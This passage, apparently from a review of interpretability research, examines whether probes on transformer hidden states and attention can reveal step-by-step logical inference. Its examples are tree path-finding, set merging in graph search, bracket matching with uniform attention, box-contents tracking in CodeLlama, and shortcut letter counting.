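In *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2025) repeated the experiment and found a flaw in the program that generated the trees. If a parent was not on the correct path, its child always had a higher number. They removed this pattern and counted an answer as correct only if the whole path was right. The model still reached 99.9% accuracy and still worked backward from the goal.

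They then tried a model with only two layers and no MLPs. It got 54% right after 50 passes through the training data when it had to write the path from the root to the goal, but 99.7% right after two passes when it had to write the same path from the goal to the root.

Every node has only one parent, so a model that starts at the goal can look up the parent, write it down, and repeat from there without ever holding the whole path internally. A probe applied before the first written step might find all the links but no path, even though the model is about to answer correctly. The order in which the model has to write its output can therefore affect whether a path forms in the hidden states.

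### Merging sets instead of following a chain

Even a model that does all its inference internally may not follow a chain. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained six-layer transformers on graphs of up to 41 nodes, with one-way links and no loops. Given a start and a goal, the model had to name the next node on a path between them.

They propose that the model stores, for each node, a set of other nodes that it can reach. In each layer, a node's token copies the set of a node at the edge of its own set and merges the two. Take a chain of rules with one condition each: cold → green → young → smart → red. The sets then grow as follows:

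| Node | Stated links | After one merge | After two merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold | green | green, young | green, young, smart, red |
| green | young | young, smart | young, smart, red |
| young | smart | smart, red | smart, red |
| smart | red | red | red |

After two merges, the set for "cold" includes "red", which is four links away. The model derives in parallel that cold leads to young and that young leads to red, then joins the two halves. The same merge adds both "smart" and "red" to the set, though one is a step higher in the proof. The set also doesn't record the order of the steps, so it contains the right conclusion but isn't a proof by itself.

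To find out whether trained models work this way, Saparov and colleagues reconstructed the computation separately for each problem, in five steps:

1. Run the model and store its hidden states, attention weights and output.
2. In the last layer, set each of the last token's attention weights to zero, and then to a large value. Mark the weight as important if either change lowers the score of the model's answer by more than a set amount.
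3. Repeat this in the earlier layers, and mark the weights that affect either the answer or the weights already marked.
4. For each marked weight, change node names and remove position information to see which parts of the prompt it depends on.
5. Starting from the first layer, keep only the transfers that earlier transfers can account for, and then drop any that don't lead to the answer.

A problem counts as explained if, for every node on the path from start to goal, an unbroken series of merges carries information to the last token.

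The researchers applied this to 2,000 problems, in groups of 100 that covered searches of 1 to 19 steps and ordinary random graphs. For a model trained on a balanced mix of short and long searches, merging explained 92% to 99% of each group. For an untrained network, it never explained more than 5% of any group, so the method doesn't find merging in every network.

These percentages show how often a complete series of merges was present, not how much of the model's behavior it accounts for. The method discards transfers that fit neither merging nor simple copying from relevant nodes. Saparov and colleagues accept that the model may use other methods alongside merging on some problems. The model also merges less efficiently than the table suggests. Only 69% to 86% of its merges used the largest sets available, so its reach didn't double in every layer.

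In principle, the reach of a transformer can grow very quickly with depth. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove that a transformer with k layers can look ahead by

1 + 2^(k − 3) steps, for k of at least 3

This is nine steps with six layers and 129 with ten, compared with the five links that Brinkmann's model can climb one at a time. The result shows that suitable weights exist but does not establish whether ordinary training will find them. The proof about learning covers only two-layer models with carefully chosen training data.

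A model therefore doesn't need five stages to carry out a five-step proof, let alone the 25 or so layers over which Zhong and colleagues' probes kept improving on Qwen3-14B. The gradual improvement is compatible with step-by-step inference, but a model could also infer the same conclusions in a few merges.

### Nested brackets without a visible stack

Attention patterns can be even less informative than hidden states. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested strings of brackets. For example, "[()]" is valid, but "([)]" is not, because its brackets close in the wrong order. A program would normally handle this with a stack, a list of the open brackets, and always close the most recent one. A transformer that did the same would attend from the current token to the last bracket still open,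 and earlier researchers had reported such attention patterns.

Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two types of bracket and up to four levels of nesting. All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy. But most of the models' second-layer attention patterns didn't look like a stack, and the patterns changed when training started from different random weights.

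The researchers measured how much two models' attention patterns differed on the same string, averaged over 40 random starts. The difference was 2.20 for models with information about position, 2.27 for models without it, and 2.85 for completely random patterns. Models that did the task almost equally well therefore had attention patterns nearly as different as random ones.

A model can even succeed when its attention is uniform, meaning that each token draws equally on everything before it. Wen and colleagues proved that this can work for strings of any length, and models with fixed uniform attention reached over 99% in practice. The trick is to make matching brackets cancel out. Suppose the first layer records each bracket's type and level, and the second layer counts an opening bracket as +1 and the bracket that closes it as −1:

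| Brackets so far | Square, level 1 | Round, level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| [ | +1 | 0 |
| [( | +1 | +1 |
| [() | +1 | 0 |

After "[()", only the square bracket is still open, so the model should close it next. If several brackets are still open, the MLP can pick the one at the deepest level. Uniform attention averages the counts, which changes their size but not which of them are zero.

Hou and colleagues' probe receives only attention weights, so on a model like this one it would detect no nesting, even though the model needs the nesting to answer correctly. A probe on the hidden states, which record each bracket's level, could detect it. Similarly, LLaMA's low usefulness scores in long ProofWriter prompts are weak evidence that it did not use the relevant facts. It may have attended broadly and separated relevant from irrelevant information outside the attention weights.

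However, the trained models did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets than on short ones, so they hadn't fully learned the rule. Adding a training penalty that encouraged matching brackets to cancel improved their accuracy on long strings. The proof is stronger evidence because it covers a model that is right at every length and whose attention shows nothing about the string's structure.

### Keeping records until someone asks

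Larger models may not build up a result as they read, even when the text describes a sequence of changes. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that described seven boxes and their contents, then gave instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Remove the jar from Box 2", and ended with "Box 1 contains the". The main results are for CodeLlama-13B, which had no special training for the task.

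A model could update its record of every box after each instruction. The researchers looked for such a record by training probes on the last token of the prompt to predict where each object was. For objects in the text, these probes were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. Probes that predicted only whether an object was in the box in question were right nearly 90% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance.

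The model also didn't seem to work through the instructions one layer at a time. If it had, the box's earlier contents should have been readable in earlier layers than its final contents, but both were easiest to read in about the same layers. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model keeps the instructions as separate records and combines the relevant ones in parallel when the question arrives.

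The model combines them partly by a shortcut. An instruction to remove an object changes the hidden states in a way that makes the model less likely to name that object later, whichever box the question is about. Probes could detect the removal at two tokens, the object's name and the box number, and were more accurate at the box number. But the model used the information at the object's name. When the researchers erased it there, the model named the object again, whereas erasing it at the box number didn't change the answer.

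This account predicted mistakes that the usual test problems don't reveal. If the hat is in Box 3, the instruction "Remove the hat from Box 0" should change nothing. On 300 problems like this, CodeLlama-13B wrongly treated the object as gone in 84% of cases, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%. Erasing the mark in the best layer corrected 66% of CodeLlama's failures.

CodeLlama therefore derives new information about a box, but not through the sequence of updates a person might write down, and not always by a valid method. A probe for the full sequence would miss what the model does well, and testing for the final contents on ordinary problems would not reveal that the model is not sensitive enough to which box an instruction names.

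### Right answers from counting letters

A model can also answer correctly without using the links. In another task, Maltoni and Ferrara gave small transformers five rules, such as A → B and B → C, and asked whether one letter leads to another.

When the model learned to write out the chain before answering, two layers and 3,072 training problems were enough for almost perfect accuracy on new problems. One set of lookups finds the rule that starts with the current letter and copies its conclusion. Another writes that conclusion as the start of the next rule. On 4,096 new problems, an average of more than 99% of the attention in these lookups went to the correct token. As with the path from goal to root, the model needs to find only one link at a time, and the chain builds up in the text.

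When the model had to answer immediately, it memorized the training problems and did little better than guessing on new ones, even with six layers and 150,000 training examples.

In an earlier version of the data, however, a two-layer model did learn to answer without writing any steps. Maltoni and Ferrara searched it for the lookups and found none. The problems with a broken chain always contained one more distinct letter than the others, and the model had learned to count the distinct letters. They didn't train a proof-tree probe on this model. But every link was in its prompt, so its hidden states could have contained a readable premise graph that the model didn't use to answer.

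### Two opposite errors

A proof-tree probe can therefore find a tree where there has been no inference, as it would after the first layer of Brinkmann's model. It can also miss inference that leaves no tree, because the model merges sets, cancels out what is irrelevant or writes the steps down one at a time.

When a probe finds a tree, researchers should check whether the result changes with the question or with what follows from the premises. In Brinkmann's model, the links would fail this check and the nodes at the last token would pass. When a probe finds no tree, researchers would do better to look for the conclusion than for the steps. A model that answers reliably must hold the answer somewhere before writing it, but it doesn't have to hold the steps in order, or at all.

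### How far the small models carry over

Most of these tasks are simpler than ProofWriter because each link has one condition and nothing is negated, so the only inference needed is following links. If a rule says that Anne is quiet when she is both kind and young, a model that merges sets of reachable attributes would wrongly conclude that she is quiet from either attribute alone. Vompa and Tammet note that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve every problem of this kind without writing intermediate steps.

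These setups also made the task easier. Brinkmann's model used one token for a node as a parent and another for the same node as a child, and the analysis covered only prompts that list the links from the bottom of the tree upward. In the models that Saparov and colleagues traced, every token could draw on every other, including later ones, which isn't possible in LLaMA and Qwen3.

Training data matters too. Saparov and colleagues also trained a model on ordinary random graphs, where long searches are extremely rare. For searches of nine or more steps, merging explained only 43% to 67% of that model's computations. Ordinary text may well also contain few clean examples of long proofs. Even with balanced data, small transformers had more trouble learning the task as the graphs grew, and increasing their size to 60 million parameters didn't help. The researchers leave open whether much larger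 models would learn it.

Pretrained models somewhat resemble the small ones, as in the backward search that Hong and colleagues traced in Gemma, but their attention heads are less specialized. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many heads take part in several reasoning tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, these shared heads mainly read information, while in Qwen models they mainly help make decisions. Tang and colleagues also note that CodeLlama, unlike some toy models, does not combine changes layer by layer. They suspect this is because their prompts name every object, which makes it easier to look things up at the end.

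The small models are counterexamples to the general claim that inference must leave a visible tree, but they can't show which method Qwen3 uses on a ProofWriter problem. To find out, researchers would have to trace Qwen3's workings on rules with several conditions.
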